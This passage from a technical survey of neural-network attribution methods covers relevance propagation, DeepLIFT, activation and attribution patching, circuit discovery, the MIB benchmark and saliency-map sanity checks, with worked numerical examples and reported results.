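f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A suitable root point for a whole network may be hard to find, or may lie so close to x that the difference between them is meaningless, as with an adversarial example. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the formula to one layer at a time, where each unit is only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

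For one unit, we can start at x and move in some direction v until the unit's weighted sum reaches zero. Feature i then receives the share wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ of the unit's relevance, so each direction gives a different rule. In the worked example, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1) has at least three reasonable root points:

- Moving straight towards the origin leads to (0, 0) and the shares 2 and −1, as in the basic rule.
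- Moving only the feature with a positive weight leads to (1, 1), and x₁ receives everything, as in the positive-only rule.
- Taking the shortest route leads to (1.5, 1.5) and gives each feature one half.

Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory does not support the rules people use. The formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning the gradient is constant between them. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. The usual rules don't include a check of this condition, because they never compute the root points.

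To test whether it holds anyway, Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights. Every rule they tested placed some root points in the wrong region. For one rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as their inputs. This counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how far the rules go wrong in trained networks.

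A second objection applies even if every root point lies in the right region. If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times (x − x̃), so it is no more stable than the gradient. If they move with the input, the formula also includes their rate of change. The theory places almost no limit on that rate, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

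These results mean that the derivation cannot serve as evidence that LRP maps are faithful, though the maps may still be faithful. Deep Taylor decomposition remains influential, and later work on transformers builds on it.

### DeepLIFT and the links between methods

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides the difference between the output and its value at a baseline. The network runs once on the input and once on the baseline, and the method compares the two values at every unit. In its Rescale version, the backward pass replaces the slope of each activation function f with the average slope between the two values:

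(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

z and z′ are the unit's weighted sums for the input and for the baseline. Using the average slope between them deals with saturation. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The average slope is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1. This matches the Integrated Gradients result but takes only one backward pass.

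Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, the basic and epsilon rules and DeepLIFT are all versions of one calculation. Each runs a backward pass with its own factor in place of the activation function's slope, and then multiplies by the input or by its difference from the baseline:

| Method | Factor at an activation function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope at z | x |
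| Basic rule (epsilon rule with ε near 0) | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the first two rows are the same. If the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes every z′ zero, and DeepLIFT also matches the basic rule. If f(0) is not zero, f(z)/z can be much larger than the slope when z is near zero. For example, a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, equals about 0.5025 at z = 0.01, so the factor there is about 50, while the slope is 0.25.

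DeepLIFT often approximates Integrated Gradients, and Sarpong and Commey report that the two converge as the steps between baseline and input become small. But DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. Consider two networks whose outputs are equal for every input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both functions.

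### What changes in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, represent each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It first multiplies activations from each pair of tokens to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ), and uses these weights to average further activations, called values. Normalisation layers rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size.

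The basic rule assumes fixed weights and an activation function with one input, so it does not cover the attention and normalisation operations in transformers. Achtibat and colleagues report that early attempts to apply it to them led to numerical instability or broke conservation. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so that no relevance flowed through them. Early implementations of that method also left out the layers between the attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

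AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through every part of the network. It uses the epsilon rule for ordinary weighted sums, except in vision transformers, where the researchers chose the gamma rule because of noisy maps. Activation functions with one input and one output pass their relevance on unchanged.

*Products of activations.* Each output O of an attention layer is a sum of products of attention weights A and values V. Gradient times input would assign the whole of each product to both factors and so count it twice. AttnLRP assigns half to each. The weight that token j places on token i receives

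R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) × Rⱼₚ

where p runs over the positions in the list of numbers. The values receive the other half. Shapley values with a zero baseline split x₁·x₂ in the same way. With three factors, however, the result depends on how the network groups them. For (x₁x₂)x₃, repeated halving gives x₃ one half and the others one quarter each, while for x₁(x₂x₃) it gives x₁ one half. The function is the same, so the rule violates implementation invariance.

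*Softmax.* AttnLRP linearises the softmax at the current scores, which gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where R′ is the relevance of the attention weights. This is where the method relaxes conservation. Suppose there are two scores, 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and that all the relevance, 1, belongs to the first weight. The first score then receives 1.1 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.27, and the second receives 0. A constant term absorbs the remaining 0.73.

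Ali and colleagues argued for strict conservation. Achtibat and colleagues reply that the softmax needs a constant term, because it outputs 1/N for each of N scores even when all the scores are zero. They also found that most of the strictly conserving versions can become numerically unstable. However, their own rule depends on where the scores' zero point is set, which is arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to both scores in a two-score softmax leaves its output unchanged but changes the relevances to about 1.52 and −1.25.

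Doubling all the inputs of a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged. The products of gradient and input therefore sum to zero, and the relevance vanishes. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant, so the relevance of each output passes unchanged to the corresponding input.

Together, these rules still amount to one modified backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this pass to forecasting models, multiplying each input by the gradient the pass computes. The pass also assigns a relevance value to every internal unit, and relevance patching uses these values to score parts of a network.

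Researchers disagree about whether these rules are enough. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that transformers also need attributions for token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP's attributions differ from the effect of removing one part of the input at a time.

AttnLRP has also been used to reduce hallucinations in multimodal language models. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used it to compare the relevance of image or audio tokens with that of text tokens. The image or audio often had low relevance when the answer was wrong. They then adjusted the attention layers' activations during each answer to raise that relevance. The share of sentences that mentioned an object absent from the picture fell from 25.6% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 52%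 to 42.7% for the older LLaVA-1.5, though LLaVA-1.5 also named fewer of the objects that were present. The method evidently changes behaviour in a useful way, but such gains do not require the relevance of each token to be accurate.

### DynamicLRP

Software for LRP usually needs separate code for each architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) avoid this by writing rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

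That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. For c = a + b, both gradients are 1 regardless of the values of a and b, so the software doesn't store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the network until it finds a stored activation. It recomputes a and b from that activation and then completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias prove that DynamicLRP's computing time grows with network size at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

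For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between the terms in proportion to their absolute values, so that a receives the share |a| / (|a| + |b|). If the sum 3 + (−1) = 2 has relevance 2, the terms receive 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the basic rule gives them 3 and −1. Both rules conserve relevance, but the absolute-value rule assigns positive relevance to a term that lowers the sum.

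DynamicLRP had a rule for 99.92% of 31,465 operations across 15 architectures. This measures how widely the software can run, so Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness separately, on four models. For a vision transformer, they blurred each picture's patches twice, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and about zero for gradient times input. DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test, so its score is no evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

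On VGG16, an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and SmoothGrad scored 1.50. SmoothGrad was better at finding pixels whose removal lowered the output, while DynamicLRP was better at finding pixels whose removal had little effect on it.

The other two models answered questions by selecting a span of text. The token with the highest relevance fell inside the selected span in 97.5% of cases for one model and 98.6% for the other. This test is fairly easy because such models score each position using the activations at that position, so an attribution method can do well by highlighting the position whose score it is explaining.

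### The normalised relevance measure

Adding up relevance at each input can hide the routes it took through the network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) starts from these routes, called walks, which pass through one unit in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the output's relevance multiplied by the share passed on at each step, scaled so that all the walks add up to 1. The relevance of any set of units, even in different layers, is the sum over the walks that pass through it. The calculation resembles adding up probabilities, except that relevance can be negative.

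With the basic rule, the worked example has four walks:

| Walk | Relevance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | −2 | −1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 | 1/2 |

x₁ has zero relevance because two large effects cancel. With the positive-only rule, both walks through h₂ have zero relevance and there is no cancellation, so the framework's results still depend on the choice of rule.

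Xiong and colleagues tested whether joint relevance predicts how units in different layers work together. They switched off each unit alone and both together, and calculated the part of the effect that depended on the combination. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, joint relevance correlated with this quantity at 0.95 for pairs and 0.45 for triples, while the sum of the units' separate relevances correlated at 0.46 and 0.01. The advantage was smaller for clusters of activations in VGG16, where the correlations were 0.40 for joint relevance and 0.33 for the sum.

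Normalisation matters most when inputs enter a network at different depths. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. They used a version of the positive-only rule that multiplies the shares by 1.5 and so does not conserve relevance. Without normalisation, relevance exploded at the early steps, which lie furthest from the output. Normalising it gave step 80 by far the highest relevance.

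## How is importance assigned to neurons, attention heads and other internal activations?

A backward pass computes gradients or relevance for every internal activation on its way to the input, so the methods described so far can also score these activations. Researchers can check the scores directly by overwriting one activation while the network runs and seeing how the output changes.

Most of this work concerns transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, sit between the attention layers. The methods assign importance to a component, which can be a single neuron, a head, a whole layer's output or the residual stream at one position.

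### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case.

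To measure a component's effect, we run the network on both prompts and store the activations. We then run the first prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with its value from the second prompt. If L is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of component n is

I(n) = L(first prompt, with n overwritten) − L(first prompt)

Because the prompts differ in only one word, components that recognise English text or predict that a name comes next have much the same activations in both. Patching therefore isolates the components that distinguish the two names, but Nanda points out that it does not show how the network predicts that a name is needed.

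The direction of the patch also affects which heads seem important. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Overwriting one of them in a correct run changes nothing, since the other still works, so both seem unimportant. Copying either one from a correct run into an incorrect run restores the answer, so both seem important. If the network needs both heads, the results are reversed. The language model GPT-2 Small has backup heads that become more active when another head fails, which hides the failed head's importance.

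Activation patching measures the effect of a particular replacement exactly, but researchers still have to interpret that effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found many variants of the method and little agreement on how to choose among them. The method also has several names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

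The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because each component needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, using the same first-order Taylor expansion that justified the input gradient. Let n be a component's activation on the first prompt and n′ its activation on the second. For a small change,

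L(n′) ≈ L(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

Subtracting L(n) gives the estimated effect:

I(n) ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying each difference by its gradient and adding up the products. Two forward passes compute the activations, and one backward pass computes ∂L/∂n for every component. Nanda estimates that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

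The estimates are also additive, so an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. True patching effects don't generally add up like this, just as occlusion's attributions for x₁·x₂ summed to twice the output.

The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot between n and n′. Suppose the output is sigmoid(h), where h is 8 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching changes the output from 0.9997 to 0.5, an effect of about −0.50. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 8, where its gradient is about 0.000335. Attribution patching therefore predicts an effect of (0 − 8) × 0.000335, or about −0.003, which makes a component that accounts for half the output look irrelevant. Starting from the second prompt, attribution patching overestimates the effect. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted effect of raising h to 8 is 2, four times the true effect of 0.50.

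As with Integrated Gradients, we can repair the estimate by averaging the gradient along the path from 8 to 0. Four evenly spaced points are enough here:

| h | Gradient of sigmoid(h) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.0452 |
| 1 | 0.1966 |

The average is 0.0623, and (0 − 8) × 0.0623 gives −0.499, very close to the true effect.

In a real network, this fix recovers the exact patching effect only if we move one activation and hold the others in place. That requires separate runs for each component, which brings back the computation we were trying to avoid. Moving the whole input from one prompt to the other takes less computation, but it changes every activation at once.

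### Conductance

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) applied Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons in this way. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, the neuron's activation y changes too. Its total conductance adds up the effect of those changes on the output F:

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. We can also split the conductance by input feature to see which features affect the output through the neuron.

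If every route from input to output passes through a layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the network y = h₁ − h₂ from the discussion of relevance propagation, moving the input from (0, 0) to (2, 1) raises h₁ from 0 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 1. Their conductances are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, the change in output.

The original software for computing conductance needed special gradient operations and scaled badly. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that total conductance equals Integrated Gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow, which let them compute it with standard gradient software. They found that DeepLIFT was faster still and performed well in practice, but it lacks the same theoretical properties.

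Conductance avoids the saturation problem, but it measures something different from activation patching. When the output is the product of two activations that both start from zero, conductance divides the effect between them, while patching, like occlusion, attributes the full effect to each.

### AtP*

AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates the patching effect itself. Like attribution patching (AtP), it uses a single gradient, but it corrects for two situations in which AtP misses important components.

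The first is saturated attention. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and another called a key for each token it can attend to. Their dot products are the scores that enter the softmax. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so a head that attends almost entirely to one token behaves like the example with h = 8. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

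The second situation is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a network with ten layers where one later layer carries the whole indirect effect, the averaged estimate is about 0.12, so the component is no longer easy to overlook.

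Kramár and colleagues concentrate on missed components because false alarms are easy to fix. Researchers can patch the highest-scoring components one at a time and discard those with little effect, but finding a missed component could require patching every component. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the effects AtP* may have missed.

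Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain AtP beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP* improved on it. For attention heads, most of the gain came from the query and key correction. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt. AtP was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts than on matched prompts. However, they tested few prompt pairs and only small components, and larger components can cause bigger errors.

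### Edges and circuits

Researchers also score edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's calculation, because a list of important heads doesn't show how the heads work together. A set of components and edges that carries out a task is called a circuit.

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input:

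score(u → v) = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

zᵤ and zᵤ′ are u's outputs on the two prompts. Scoring every edge still takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues found that this simple method outperformed the existing methods of automated circuit discovery, which patched activations directly.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes how the method fails completely when L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched network's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. Before any patching, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient at a minimum is also zero, so every edge scores zero. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient over blends of the two inputs, where the divergence is no longer at its minimum.

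### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient instead of averaging it. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from relevance propagation:

I(n) ≈ (n′ − n) · ρ(n)

ρ(n) is the number by which relevance propagation multiplies the activation n to get its relevance. RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as AtP, but its backward pass uses relevance-propagation rules, most of them the same as AttnLRP's:

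- Normalisation layers treat their scaling factor as a constant.
- Activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, use the ratio of output to input in place of the slope.
- Ordinary weighted sums use the basic rule.
- Multiplicative gates, which multiply two activations together, assign half the relevance to each. Only the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models in the experiment have these gates.

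Attention layers had no special rule, so the softmax kept its ordinary gradient.

A small example shows why the first rule can help. Suppose a normalisation layer scales pairs of numbers to length 1, and patching replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The layer's first output drops from 1 to 0. The gradient predicts no change, because at (1, 0) a small increase in the first number affects only the pair's length, which the layer scales back to 1. The first rule holds the scaling factor constant and correctly predicts a change of −1. The prediction is exact here because both pairs have the same length.

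The second rule helps where an activation function is flat. GELU reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, near an input of −0.75. If patching changes that input to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The rule instead uses the ratio of output to input, about 0.227, and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. RelP is still an approximation, however. If patching changes the input to 1, the rule predicts a rise of 0.40, but the true rise is 1.01.

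Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Rounded to two decimals, the correlations with the true patching effects were:

| Model | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
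| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

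RelP had a higher correlation than AtP in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where AtP was already very accurate. The largest gains were on MLP outputs and the residual stream, which fits Nanda's earlier finding that AtP works badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small.

RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the experiment, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. All of these results come from one task with closely matched prompts. Since the comparison used plain AtP, it doesn't show whether RelP is better than AtP*, which, unlike RelP, corrects for saturated attention.

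*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that needs no second prompt. It starts from the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the chosen token, and passes it backwards through a linearised network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that reaches it. For long passages with questions, the method took 129 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

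On the indirect-object task, the scores that Jantsch and colleagues' method gave all 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to about 900 heads that have almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise. Their method also starts from a single logit, so it misses heads that help the right answer by suppressing competing answers.

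### Attribution graphs and the choice of units

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a high importance score for it can be hard to interpret. A common remedy is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

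Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, attributes an output to such features. It replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose learned features approximate those layers' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model. Ameen Ali and colleagues did the same to keep relevance constant in transformers.

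With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features and other terms. For example, if two earlier features have activations of 2 and 5, and their connections to a later feature have weights of 3 and −0.4, they contribute 6 and −2. In an attribution graph, each feature is a node and each contribution is an edge, and researchers remove the weak edges to make the graph readable. In one well-known graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas lead to features that promote the answer "Austin".

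These contributions are exact for the replacement model, which may reach the same answer differently from the original. The graph includes the transcoder's errors as extra nodes so that the contributions still add up, but nobody knows what those nodes mean. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token instead of another. Researchers therefore test the graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Barez and colleagues treat work with replacement models as a separate branch of circuit discovery.

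The extra work of learning features would be worthwhile if they gave much smaller circuits than neurons do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found such a difference in Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, about 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. The feature circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along the integration path.

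Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits can consist of relatively few neurons. If so, researchers could study small circuits without training a replacement network or accepting its errors. The result from Pythia-70M doesn't rule this out, because the size of a circuit depends on the attribution method as well as on the units. A method that ranks important neurons too low needs a larger circuit to include them all. In the same experiment, RelP found more faithful neuron circuits than Integrated Gradients did, so at least part of the circuit's apparent size was due to the method. Small neuron circuits could still be hard to interpret, since each neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

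### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers needed a common test because there were so many methods and units. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes a track for finding circuits. Researchers submit circuits or importance scores, and the organisers evaluate them on a private test set. The track has 12 combinations of task and model, and the tasks include indirect-object prompts, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

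To test a ranking, the benchmark keeps the k highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of all the others with their values from a second prompt. L(k) is the logit of the right answer minus that of the second prompt's answer. With N components in total, faithfulness is

Faith(k) = (L(k) − L(0)) / (L(N) − L(0))

Faithfulness is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full network. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked especially well in a 2025 competition on this benchmark.

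### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the importance scores directly on this kind of test. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size k and turns the scores into a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each component:

mask = sigmoid(score + c)

The method chooses the constant c so that the masks add up to k. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, their masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for k = 2 they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component's activation then becomes a weighted average of its normal value and its value from the second prompt. With a mask of 0.71, for example, the normal value gets 71% of the weight. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the network still favors the right answer.

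Earlier mask-learning methods trained a separate mask for each circuit size and needed an extra penalty to keep the circuit small. This method's random k makes both unnecessary and produces a single ranking for all sizes. Smaller circuits sit inside larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name. Arora and colleagues prove that training the mask with one step of simple gradient descent produces, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients in which the points on the path have different weights and the scores are shifted to have a mean of zero. Further training can then correct errors in these scores.

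Arora and colleagues report that a version of Matryoshka Attribution that ranks edges came first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, Matryoshka Attribution also beat all the methods that they had tuned, including AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients and activation patching. Its rankings agreed with the weaker gradient-based methods' rankings on attention heads, but not on MLP layers.

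A circuit that matched the full network at every size would have a faithfulness of 1 throughout and would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits reproduce the network unusually well. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the metric on this point. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit that favours the right answer far more strongly than the full network does can score much higher than 1, and high values at some sizes can hide poor results at others.

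Their second criticism is that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with at least 50% of the components take up half of the range, while those with 1% or less take up under 1%. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because a circuit that includes every component works.

They therefore propose measuring compactness, the share of cases where the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This measure gives small circuits much more weight and doesn't reward exaggerated logits. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on compactness than Integrated Gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others. Training it on small circuits more often could make it beat Integrated Gradients, but this lowered its benchmark score.

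## Do attribution maps depend on what the network has learned?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If an attribution map reflects that learning, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps from some popular methods barely change. For example, they applied guided backpropagation to a bone X-ray, first with a network trained on such X-rays and then with a copy whose weights were entirely random. The two maps were almost indistinguishable.

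### The two randomisation tests

In the weight-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down to the input. At each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained.

The label-randomisation test compares maps from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it got more than 95% of its training labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, so it does no better than chance on new pictures. If the two networks' maps still look alike, the method can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

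The networks were Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Four measures compared the maps:

- the rank correlation of the absolute attributions, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of size
- the rank correlation of the attributions with their signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, spreads and patterns of small patches
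- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each region

All four were close to zero when real maps were compared with random noise. But Adebayo and colleagues set no passing score, so whether a method passed was still partly a matter of judgement.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
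| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlighted region breaks up |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map barely changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also fails. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation.

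### Why the outline survives multiplication by the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results because the input itself shapes their maps. For an input of (0, 1, 10) and gradients of (2, −1, 1), the products are (0, −1, 10). Replacing the gradients with unrelated ones, (−1, 1, −2), gives (0, 1, −20). Both maps rank the features in the same order by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the order reverses and the rank correlation is −1.

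A photograph has so many pixels that random signs bring the signed correlation close to zero. On Inception v3, this happened almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, even though a person could still make out the bird in the map. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied to the test in 2018 by showing that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

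In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity between the maps to multiplication by the input. They ran the checks on text classifiers too, and found that the conclusions about images do not apply directly to text.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that, for a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method returns approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

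A patch of two pixels is enough to show how. Suppose the network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each appears twice, once with a weight of +1 into the class score and once with a weight of −1. For the patch (1, 0), only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce a positive result, so the ReLUs block the others. Guided backpropagation also discards the negative signals from above, which leaves one copy of each active filter:

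(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

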